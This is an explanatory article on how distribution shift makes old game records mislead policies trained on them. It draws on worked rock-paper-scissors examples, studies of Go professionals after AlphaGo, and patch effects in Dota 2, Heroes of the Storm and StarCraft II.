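# When old game records no longer match current players, and how to test for it

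## Why past games can mislead a policy

Many game-playing programs learn from records of games people have played. Online game servers hold many such records, which show real players trying to win. But by the time a program trained on them faces opponents, those opponents may use different characters and strategies, and the game's publisher may have changed the rules. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between how often situations occur in the training data and how often they occur in use.

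A policy is the program's rule for choosing moves, usually a neural network that takes in what the player has observed so far and returns an action. An episode is one complete game, from first move to result. In many competitive games, each player also brings a team composition, which is the player's choice of characters and their equipment or moves. The population is the set of players, with their strategies and teams, that a policy can meet in a given period. The metagame is the strategies and teams that are popular at the time. A patch is an official update that changes a game's rules or the strength of its characters.

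The simplest way to learn from records is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action that a recorded player took. The policy picks up the recorded players' habits, including bad ones. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to maximise return, the sum of rewards over an episode, so it may play better than the people it learned from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the dataset stays fixed throughout training and the policy does not interact with the game until training is over. Self-play needs no human records. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself, so the resulting games give no direct evidence of how people play.

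People and programs can both be rated on a ladder, a public ranking system that matches players for rated games. The ladder on Pokémon Showdown, a website for Pokémon battles, displays three ratings. Elo is a single number that goes up after a win and down after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. Glicko-1 adds a second number for how uncertain the first one is. GXE is the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen player on the ladder. Smogon's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Ratings*, a guide from the main forum for competitive Pokémon, points out that Elo and Glicko can't represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern, because their formulas imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A rating is also relative to whoever is on the ladder at the time, so the same GXE ten years apart is an estimate against two different groups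 of players.

### The objective and the population behind it

How good a policy is depends on whom it meets. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, the paper behind the Pokémon system Metamon, treat the opponent as a hidden part of the environment and look for the policy with the highest expected return over opponents and teams. Write o for an opponent, c for the teams in play, p(o, c) for how often that combination comes up, and R(π; o, c) for the average return of policy π against it. The quantity to maximise is

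J(π) = Σ p(o, c) × R(π; o, c),

where the sum runs over all opponents and teams. Each R is itself an average over the game's chance events. It adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody can give the learner the true p. Training on an archive puts the archive's frequencies, p_old, in its place, a step that Grigsby and colleagues admit rests on a false assumption. If the rules have stayed the same, the resulting error is

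J_now(π) − J_old(π) = Σ [p_now(o, c) − p_old(o, c)] × R(π; o, c).

A policy suffers only if some opponents or teams have become more or less common and it does better against some of them than against others. Data are representative when opponents, teams and situations occur in them about as often as in the population the policy will face. The difference in return between the data and that population is then close to zero for every policy.

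In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and past opponents played rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 a game against them, and no other policy does better. If current opponents play rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, the same policy averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

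| Policy | Return a game, old opponents | Return a game, current opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Always rock | 0 | +0.4 |
| Always scissors | −0.4 | 0 |
| Clone of the old players (60/20/20) | 0 | +0.16 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

The policy that was best against the old population is the worst in the table against the current one. The clone does better than before, but by luck, because it plays a lot of rock and scissors has become popular. Distribution shift is not always harmful, but a policy tuned to one population can lose the most when that population changes.

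How much the policy loses depends on how far the player population has shifted. If a fraction λ of current games come from the new population and the rest from the old, always playing paper earns 0.4 − 0.8λ. Earnings fall by 0.08 when one game in ten is new, and the policy breaks even when half are. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the same point for games in general. A best response to a slightly wrong model of the opponent does only slightly worse, but a response to a badly wrong model can do much worse. In poker, Johanson and colleagues found that strategies fitted to one opponent exploited that opponent very well but did poorly against others, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017).

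### Why held-out old games do not show the loss

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold out some of the data, train on the rest, and score the result on the held-out part. This catches a policy that has memorised particular games, but it cannot catch the loss in the example, because a random sample of the old games has the same 60/20/20 split as the games used for training. Always playing paper scores about +0.4 on both. A larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. With 10,000 held-out games, the estimate would normally fall within 0.016 of +0.4, but the true score against current players would still be −0.4.

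Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how models degrade over time outside games, using Amazon reviews, abstracts of scientific papers and a century of school yearbook portraits. They trained each model on everything up to a cutoff date, then tested it on held-out data from the training years and on data from later years. The kinds of model that were most accurate within the training period tended to degrade fastest after it, because they relied on details specific to that period. Always playing paper has the same weakness, since it depends on opponents favoring rock. The comparison with games is loose, though, because a human opponent may well adapt to a policy, while a yearbook portrait does not change in response to a classifier.

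Splitting a game archive by date is better than splitting it at random, but it can reveal only changes that happened before the archive ends. Detecting later changes requires a statistical comparison of the archive with current games.

### Four ways an archive and current play come apart

A rule change is the easiest to see. It alters R, because the same two teams playing the same way can now get a different result, and it usually alters p as well, because players respond. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) tracks both changes in *League of Legends*, where two teams of five pick and ban characters called champions before each match. The paper covers 1,090 champion changes in 40 patches around the ten world championships from 2016 to 2025. The share of games in which a champion was picked or banned rose by 7.8 percentage points between the preceding regional games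 and the championship for champions that the patches had strengthened, and fell by 12.6 points for those they had weakened.

*Drafting for the Players* (Segan, Pysher and Lipson, 2026) provides a rough control for a similar game, *Heroes of the Storm*. It compares each hero's win rate across pairs of 90-day windows, corrected for chance. Among heroes with no changes in the patch notes, win rates a year apart correlated at 0.91. For heroes with two or more changes, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.80. Patches therefore explain much of the change in win rates, but not all of it, because an unchanged hero can still become stronger or weaker as other heroes change.

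Players change too, even under fixed rules. Newcomers arrive, others leave, and those who stay get better or worse or take up new characters. Segan and colleagues can measure the effect because their model predicts the winner of a match from the heroes and each player's past results. It was right 62.74% of the time with everything up to date, 62.18% with a year-old model of the heroes but current player records, and 57.84% with both a year old. In 23.4% of player slots, the person had no games on record a year earlier, and those slots accounted for about half of the lost accuracy. These figures don't carry over directly to a policy, because the model predicts results instead of playing. It also relies on records of each player, so turnover hurts it more than it would hurt a policy that keeps no records of its opponents.

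The strategies and teams in use can change even when the rules and the players stay the same. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analysed three weeks of tournaments in the Pokémon trading card game. They calculated a deck's expected win rate by the same sum as J(π) above, weighting its win rate against each rival deck by how common that rival is. The most popular deck, built around the Pokémon Dragapult, made up 15.5% of the field but had an expected win rate of only 46.7%. A deck built around Grimmsnarl had a 5.1% share and an expected win rate of 52.7%. Grimmsnarl beats Dragapult but loses badly to a third deck, Mega Absol, so part of its success comes from Dragapult's popularity. If Dragapult players switched to Mega Absol, Grimmsnarl's expected win rate would drop even though no card had changed. Ramos and Soria's model of how decks spread puts downward pressure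 on Dragapult's share and upward pressure on Grimmsnarl's, but three weeks of data cannot show whether players then switched decks in that way.

The last cause is selection, which can make an archive a skewed sample even of the games of its own day. Pokémon Showdown deletes the record of a battle after a short while unless somebody saves it, and Grigsby and colleagues mention that players save battles to study them, share a fun outcome or document a tournament. The *Heroes of the Storm* data contain no games from China. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose past opponents played each move a third of the time, but players were three times as likely to save a game in which the opponent played rock. The archive would then show 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, as in the example. Always playing paper would appear to average +0.4 per game, but it would have averaged 0 even against the opponents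 of that day. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) lists sample selection bias separately from non-stationary distributions.

The causes need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them. Dropping all games from before a certain patch helps with changed rules, but it doesn't correct for people choosing which games to save.

### Actions the records do not cover

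Even if the player population never changed, a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning might still choose an action that recorded players hardly ever took in that situation. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as having support in a given state if its share of the recorded actions there exceeds a small threshold. For actions without support, the learner's value estimates are mostly guesswork. Some guesses are too high, and a learner that looks for the highest value tends to pick those actions. No new games arrive during training to correct the mistake. In play, such an action can lead to positions that are even rarer in the data, where the estimates are worse.

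*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with a simulated running robot. A policy was trained on recorded runs, then continued learning only from its own new runs. Its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. The simulator stayed the same, but the policy was now visiting parts of it where the value estimates were poor enough to make a good policy much worse.

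The term "distribution shift" is used for two different problems. *CoupVisor* (2026), a study of decision support for a bluffing card game, calls distribution shift the characteristic failure of offline reinforcement learning, referring to actions that the logged data never covered. People also use the term for a change in the opponents. It is clearer to call the first problem "unsupported actions" and the second "population shift".

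In the rock-paper-scissors example, paper has plenty of support. The old players chose it in a fifth of their games, and its value against them is known almost exactly. The only problem is population shift. If nobody in the archive had ever played scissors, then scissors would be an unsupported action. The learner would have no results for it and could badly misjudge it even against the same players. The standard remedy for unsupported actions is pessimism, which marks them down so that the policy stays close to what recorded players did. Because paper is well supported, pessimism would not stop a policy from always playing it.

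Cloning does not estimate values, so it avoids inflated estimates, but it still depends on coverage. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tested clones of human players in a cooperative card game with hints and found that cloning worked where the data were dense. The clones learned to play cards they had received no hint about, as people sometimes do, but they did so in different situations than people do.

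Old records of a large game normally have both gaps in coverage and outdated strategy frequencies. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a combination of strategies as covered only if the dataset contains every state and action that those strategies can reach. It judges this infeasible in large games when each player's possible deviations must be covered too. A new metagame makes coverage worse because it produces more out-of-distribution (OOD) episodes, which are games whose opponents, teams or situations are rare or absent in the training data. In these games, the policy may mispredict the opponent and also have few recorded replies to draw on. More games from the old period can fill some of the gaps, but they still reflect how often the old population used each strategy.

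## Go: how professional play changed after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Within two years, players could download free programs built on the same methods, and professionals began to train with them. The rules of Go did not change during this time, so any change in how professionals play is a population shift.

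### Move quality and novelty from 1950 to 2021

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player actually made. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) is

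DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo puts the chance of winning at 52% after its own move and 49% after the player's, the move scores 97. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues judged a game from 1955 by the same standard as a game from 2020. They also gave each player a separate baseline, so the trend mostly reflects individual players getting better or worse rather than strong players replacing weak ones.

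The Novelty Index measures how early a game departs from all previous games in the database. It is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence so far new, so a game with a new sequence at move 8 scores 52, and later novelty scores lower. Even if players remain equally inventive, the index should fall over time because, as games accumulate, a new game can match an earlier one for longer. The index did fall for decades, then jumped after strong Go programs arrived.

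A regression on all 5.8 million moves connects the two measures. It compares each game's first novel move with all the other moves, before and after strong AI arrived, controlling for player and stage of the game. Its coefficients give the following averages, in points of win rate, with other moves before strong AI set to zero.

| | Before strong AI | After strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
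| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, the first novel move in a game was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse, because first novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. But each game has only one such move among the 60, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could explain much more than that only if it works indirectly, for example by leading to positions that players then handle better, which the regression does not test.

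### Improvement in moves that differ from KataGo's

Professionals could have improved just by memorising what the programs play. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and recalculated the trend. The quality of the remaining moves still rose by a similar amount after 2016. Novelty also rose among moves that differed from KataGo's.

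The remaining improvement means that players also changed moves other than the ones they swapped for KataGo's favourites. A developer who made only those swaps in an old archive would therefore not bring it fully up to date.

The check does not rule out copying. Analysis tools for Go show several promising moves in a position, and a player who learned the second-best one would still count as differing from KataGo. A player may also have studied with another program that preferred a different move. Two further results make it less likely that memorisation explains the whole effect. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorised sequences are of little direct use because 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence in the database by move 21. Quality also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

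Shin and colleagues also tested whether the rise in novelty came from players copying AI. They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, treated them as if they had been played just before strong AI arrived, and recalculated which human moves were new. The trend hardly changed, so most of the new sequences were not copied from those games. But players may have studied other AI games, since a program can generate far more than these.

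### When the improvement began

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), dates the change more exactly. It analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Its measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the difference in win rate between the program's move and the player's. The DQI subtracts this same quantity from 100. The study used a different program, Leela Zero, and covered whole games. The average gap was 3.49 percentage points and the median 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes raises the average.

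The gap hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became available as open-source software. The improvement came in roughly the first 50 moves, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140. Before Leela Zero, professionals could mainly see which moves AlphaGo played. With Leela Zero and the tools built on it, they could enter any position and see candidate moves, estimated win rates and likely continuations. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from access to the program's reasoning. That may be right, but the dates alone cannot separate this explanation from two others: the new tools gave players far more material to study, and players had had longer to digest AlphaGo's ideas.

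Unlike the later study, the earlier one has a comparison group. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where Go professionals have little time to study and no powerful computer. After October 2017, the gap fell by 0.278 points more for players outside the military than for players who were serving when the programs came out (standard error 0.094). Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the difference was 0.076 (standard error 0.133), which could easily be chance. A test on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, found no significant effect of military service itself on their play.

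Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, place the start earlier, at the February 2017 release of a program called Leela. They compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, the average move gave up 2.47 points of win rate compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points (30.5%) smaller. The improvement was larger among younger players and early in the game. The study compares all the months before February 2017 with all the months after it, so most of the improvement could have come at the end of 2017.

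### How much of the change AI caused

The timing is strong evidence that AI programs improved professional play in the opening. Quality had been flat for decades, rose soon after players got the programs, and rose more for those who could use them. The military comparison is the best single piece of evidence, but soldiers lost access to training partners and most tournaments as well as to the programs. After 2017, players could also pick up new ideas from other people in training and at tournaments, so the comparison cannot show whether they learned directly from a program or from colleagues who had used one.

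Another difficulty with using a Go program as the judge is that players who study with programs of the KataGo family will tend to make moves that KataGo rates highly, whether or not those moves are better for a human who must play out the game. In the Korean data, winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 points against 3.88). This suggests that the scores are related to winning, but it doesn't show that every gain in score since 2017 is an equal gain in strength.

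Other changes began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, record how the estimates shift, and repeat this many times. Groups of stones and contested areas whose ownership shifts together get a strong link, especially if they are close to each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. Average tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level.

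Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began around the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone. It seems unlikely that professionals learned much from these programs, since Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, give Crazy Stone a rating of about 2,000, against almost 4,000 for the best human. The internet is a more plausible cause. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that the popularity of opening moves had been changing faster and faster since players went online in the 1990s. Larger and better-connected groups of players could spread a new idea, or abandon an old one, without AI. Human play had also been becoming more like the programs' play long before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*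 (2022) cites replays of 300 years of games in which the human players' moves matched those of an AlphaGo-like program more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017.

Chess shows that strong programs don't always produce a sudden improvement in human play. Bilalić and colleagues scored 11.6 million moves from games involving the world's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors in each year from 1985 to 2021. The best players improved gradually, with no clear jump when chess programs based on neural networks appeared in the late 2010s. One likely reason is that older chess programs were already much stronger than any human, so the new ones had less to add than AlphaGo's successors did in Go. Another likely reason is that Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game, because top players know them so well, so chess openings could have changed a good deal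 without affecting the results. In Go, the early part of the game changed most.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI made players more inventive and whether that inventiveness then made them better. They also leave open how AI might have improved play if not through novelty, and how the new moves differ in kind from older ones.

It makes little difference to a policy trained on old games whether AI or the internet changed how its opponents play, because the archive is out of date either way. The cause matters more for predicting the next shift. If AI was responsible, the release of a much stronger program is a warning that existing human records may soon stop matching current play.

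### What records from before 2016 leave out

Counting particular sequences is a better way to find which positions an old archive is missing, because averages of move quality don't show this. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted the patterns formed by the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players call the standard versions of these sequences joseki and learn them much as chess players learn openings. The pattern that became the most common after Leela's release had almost never appeared before it, then quickly reached 18.7% of all corner patterns played. The five patterns most popular before the release soon fell out of use.

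Play also became more uniform. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also report that the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This means the chance that two patterns drawn at random are the same rose from about one in 200 to one in 20. Novelty could rise at the same time because the Novelty Index is based on the whole board. Two games can use the same popular corner pattern but combine it with other moves in new ways. The study has no comparison group, so it is better evidence that play changed than of why it did.

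Beheim used a coarser measure, describing each opening by its first two moves and calculating how much the mix of openings differed from one year to the next. The difference spiked in 2018 and has since returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the main families of openings are the same as in the late 20th century. But a small difference between consecutive years does not show that the old openings have returned. If play shifted in 2018 and then stayed the same, each later year would look much like the one before, while an archive from 2010 would still be outdated. The measure also leaves out everything after the second move, so a policy trained on older games would have seen similar first moves but would be less prepared for the corner fights that follow.

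The differences continue after the opening. In Cerioli and colleagues' data, games since 2016 also have higher average tension through the middle game than games from 2000 to 2015. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement in the quality of moves in that phase. Players may be reaching different positions without playing them any better, and a test that tracked only playing strength would miss that.

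An archive that pools old and new games underrepresents new patterns. Of Beheim's 118,348 games, 31,559, or about 27%, date from 2016 or later. If a corner pattern was absent before 2016 and has made up 18.7% of corner patterns ever since, it would make up only about 5% in an archive with that mix of dates. A policy cloned from the whole archive would predict the pattern about a quarter as often as it now occurs and would have correspondingly few examples of how to answer it. Keeping only the recent games would correct the frequencies but discard nearly three-quarters of the data, including many positions that still come up.

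It is unknown how many games such a policy would lose. All of these studies measure how people play, and none trains a policy on games from before 2016 and tests it against current professionals. In the notation of the previous section, they show that p(o, c) has changed but do not measure R(π; o, c), the policy's return against each kind of opponent. A policy that played the underlying fights well might lose little when it met an unfamiliar corner pattern, while one that had mostly memorised joseki might do badly.

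Go also shows that programs built to play against people can change how people play. Professionals now train with KataGo every day, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, so their play depends partly on which programs they can study. If a developer trains a strong policy on human games and releases it publicly, people may learn from it. The training records would then describe how people used to play.

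## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: patches, hero choices and old match records

The rules of Go stayed the same while its players changed. The publishers of Dota 2 and StarCraft II also patch the rules, so a patch can make old match records out of date before anyone has learned a new strategy.

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and the teams choose their heroes in a draft before the match. In the format professionals play, each team's captain picks and bans heroes in a fixed order, and no hero can appear twice. Cook, Summerville and Colton (2017) put the number of heroes at 112 in *Off The Beaten Lane*, a survey of AI problems in games of this kind. That allows about 134 million teams of five, far more than professionals could play between patches. A model therefore usually has to evaluate a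 team from what its heroes did in other matches.

### How a patch changes what a hero's name means

A hero's value depends on the items, the map and the other heroes. Cook and colleagues mention one hero who can attack up to five targets at once, so an item that adds damage may be worth five times as much to that hero as to others. If a patch makes the item more expensive, the hero gets weaker even though the hero doesn't appear in the patch notes.

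A major patch changes hundreds of details, such as the price of an item or the number of seconds before a player can use a skill again. It can also alter the map or the order of the draft. Some effects take weeks to appear. For example, a stronger item makes one hero better, more teams pick that hero, and a second hero who is good against the first becomes more valuable. Old records list both heroes under the same names before and after these changes. Cook and colleagues warned in 2017 that after a patch, archives and the systems trained on them "no longer represent how the game currently plays". They did not measure how much worse such systems perform.

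They suggested assessing a patch by running old matches again through a simple model of combat with the new numbers. AI players would take over where a hero now survived a fight that used to be fatal. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries out a strict version of the replay step for Generals.io, a much simpler online strategy game. Its simulator replayed 10,000 recent ranked games, and the board matched the game's own engine after each of 3.9 million turns. This was done to check the simulator, but the same procedure could detect rule changes. If an old record no longer produces the same boards under the current rules, the rules have changed. The procedure would not detect changes in players' strategies.

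Patches also tend to change the characters that appear most often in the records. Kwak found that when the publisher of *League of Legends* weakened champions, it mainly chose the ones that teams picked and banned most. An archive has the most data on those champions, so the amount of data on a character is a poor guide to whether the data are still correct.

### Describing heroes by their abilities

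Most models of Dota 2 drafts identify each hero by number, using one-hot encoding. With four heroes, the first becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. *Beyond the Meta* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues, 2023) points out two problems with this. A fifth hero needs a fifth position, which the trained network does not have. And if a patch turns a healer into an attacker, the hero's encoding stays the same. The paper calls a change "breaking" if the model can no longer run, "impactful" if it runs but does substantially worse, and "unimpactful" if its performance hardly changes. Breaking changes are obvious, but telling impactful changes from unimpactful ones takes analysis.

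Their alternative describes a hero by what the hero can do. They collected the properties of every ability in each patch, such as how much it slows an enemy, and added the hero's basic attributes. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the abilities into 68 groups of similar ones. A hero's description is the number of abilities it has in each group. With only three groups, a hero with two abilities in the first and one in the third would be (2, 0, 1). Adding the descriptions of a team's five heroes gives a description of the team, also with 68 numbers. New heroes can be described in the same format, and a hero's description is updated when the hero is redesigned.

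To test this, Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how many kills each team would have at the end of a professional match. They had 61,254 matches from seven patches, 7.27 to 7.33. They trained the networks on 27,171 matches from the first five patches and held out another 8,491 from the same patches for testing. They also tested the networks on all 16,564 matches from patch 7.32, which added a hero called Muerta, and all 2,235 from patch 7.33, which added a new type of hero. One baseline received only the length of the match, and the other also received the one-hot codes. The scores are AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

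| Input to the network | Held-out matches, 7.27–7.31 | Patch 7.32 | Patch 7.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Match length and hero codes | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Match length and ability groups | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The ability-based network did as well on the later patches as on the earlier ones, which is encouraging. But comparing it with the hero-code network is not a fair test of whether hero names go out of date. The hero-code network's accuracy was already at chance on the old patches, so it had no room to fall when the game changed. A fair test would need a baseline that works on the patches it was trained on.

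The result for new heroes is also uncertain. The paper gives no separate score for matches with Muerta. If Muerta appeared in only a small share of the matches from patch 7.32, the network could have misjudged every match with Muerta without much effect on the average. The ability data cover all seven patches, and the paper does not say whether the clustering left out the last two. If it included them, the groups already reflected Muerta's abilities.

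The score is hard to interpret. AUC applies to a choice between two classes, and the paper doesn't explain how it divided kill counts into two classes. The network also uses the length of the match as an input, which nobody knows until the match is over. In the studies described below, models that predict the winner from the heroes alone are usually right in fewer than 60% of matches. Predicting kills is a different task, but an AUC of 0.85 is high enough that the result needs to be replicated.

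Grouping abilities also discards detail. If a patch raises an ability's damage by 10%, the ability will probably stay in its group, and the hero's description will not change. Many balance changes are about that small. The method works better for new and redesigned heroes than for small adjustments.

### What an outdated hero model loses

The Dota 2 papers don't measure how much accuracy a prediction model loses as it ages, but a study of *Heroes of the Storm* does. Segan and colleagues tested a model that predicts the winner from the heroes, map and skill level, without knowing who is playing. A current version was right 56.84% of the time and a year-old version 55.62%. The model's advantage over a coin flip shrank from 6.84 points to 5.62, a loss of 18%. The heroes and their match-ups had changed in that year. Missing heroes and small samples don't explain the loss, because all 90 heroes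 were already in the year-old data, with at least 3,779 games each at every skill level.

They also replayed 2.8 years of the game through 36 successive versions to see how often the model needed updating. A model that was never updated was on average 1.00 point less accurate than one retrained after every version. Recalculating the heroes' win rates after each version, without retraining the network, recovered 0.36 points of the loss. Retraining every three versions, or about quarterly, reduced the loss to 0.02 points, and retraining every six reduced it to 0.06. Ordinary names therefore work well for existing heroes if somebody keeps the model up to date.

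Segan and colleagues then froze the model's weights and tested it on a patch they had not used to build it. Accuracy from the draft alone was 57.22%, about the same as the 57.19% on games from the previous spring. However, the model still received up-to-date hero statistics, and the test excluded the 7,341 games (about 8% of the total) with the patch's new hero, Xal'atath. Describing heroes by their abilities ought to help most with new heroes, but neither this study nor *Beyond the Meta* reports how well its model predicts games that include them. Accuracy might also drop more in a game whose patches make bigger changes.

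A hero's role can also change while its win rate stays the same. *Beyond Win Rates* (2025) proposes comparing which characters teams pick together before and after a patch. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of frequencies and is zero when they are identical. If a character's usual teammates change so much that it falls into a different cluster, its role has probably changed. The method needs enough games from after the patch, so it can't give an early warning.

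### Predicting professional matches from other players' games

Professional matches are scarce compared with public ones, and a patch can make the older ones obsolete, so developers are tempted to add games by other players. But professionals play differently, so this adds another difference between the records and what they are used for. In *Win Prediction in Esports*, Hodge, Devlin and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in Dota 2. They used 270 professional and 1,663 public matches from a period of less than six weeks without a major patch, so rule changes can't explain the results. Even the public players had ratings above 6,000, which put them in roughly the top 0.2%.

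The researchers tested their models mainly on the Kiev Major, a professional tournament with 113 matches, after training them on everything else, including the other 157 professional matches. For comparison, they also trained models on the first two-thirds of the mixed matches and predicted the rest. They tried two standard methods: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input, and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

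Using only the heroes chosen, the best model was right in 58.75% of the mixed matches and 55.75% of the tournament matches. The tournament result is 63 correct out of 113, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. Hodge and colleagues suggest that professionals prepare drafts against particular opponents, which makes their choices different from other players'.

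The state of the match after 20 minutes was much more informative. A random forest did best on the mixed matches, with 76.17%, but fell to 68.14% on the tournament. A logistic regression using only the difference in kills did best on the tournament, with 75.22%, and got 74.14% on the mixed matches. Being ahead in kills means much the same thing at any level, whereas the forest may have picked up patterns specific to the public games. This is only suggestive, because the tournament had just 113 matches and the best of several models was chosen for each set. The study also didn't train a model on the professional matches alone, so its results don't show how much the public games helped.

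### Choosing a draft instead of predicting its result

All these models predict results for drafts that people chose. Being wrong about a team nobody picks doesn't lower a model's accuracy, but a policy that chooses its own drafts could pick that team every time.

In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using 1.94 million recorded drafts from *Heroes of the Storm*. They trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning, then built a drafter that searches ahead through possible picks and bans for the draft the model rates highest. Of the drafter's teams, 63% included a trio of heroes that people had played together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams. One trio, seen 13 times among 3.73 million recorded teams, appeared in about 22% of the drafter's teams.

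However, the model was not measurably worse at judging rare teams. In 260,539 later games, about 92% of the extra value it predicted for rare combinations of heroes showed up in the results, compared with 87% for common ones. Its main error was to overrate the teams it rated highest by about 1.4 percentage points. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. These results come from rare teams that people chose to play under the same balance version as the training data, so they don't show what happens after a patch. A rule change that ruined that trio would affect more than a fifth of the drafter's teams but hardly any teams chosen by people.

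In *Drafting for the Players*, Segan and colleagues compared an up-to-date drafter with a copy built from data a year older. Neither drafter had information about who was playing. A separate model estimated that the up-to-date drafter's teams had a 53.3% chance of winning, with a 95% interval of 51.8% to 54.8%. The advantage is modest, and it was not tested in matches played with those teams. It also covers only the draft, which is 16 picks and bans in *Heroes of the Storm*, while a policy that plays the match makes many more decisions.

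### AlphaStar Unplugged: 1.4 million StarCraft II games

StarCraft II usually has two players. Each chooses one of three races with different units, gathers resources and builds an army on a map that is mostly hidden from view. In 2019 Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top level of human play by imitating recorded games and then playing many more. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) asked how well a policy could play if it learned only from recorded games.

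Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, has released about 20 million games from its ladder. For technical reasons, the researchers kept only versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2, which left nearly 5 million. They then kept only players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, the top 22%, which left about 1.4 million games, or 2.8 million records counting each player's side separately. An average record has roughly 1,250 decisions, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each one, so no archive could cover more than a tiny part of the possibilities.

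The games span two balance patches and ten maps. Mathieu and colleagues treat all of them as one game because they consider the rule differences "small enough to be ignored". In the terms of *Beyond the Meta*, they judged the patches unimpactful, but they report no experiment to support this. The decision is reasonable for a benchmark, because every learning method gets the same mixture of rules and the comparison between methods is still fair. But a fair comparison doesn't show that a policy trained this way would play well against players using a later version.

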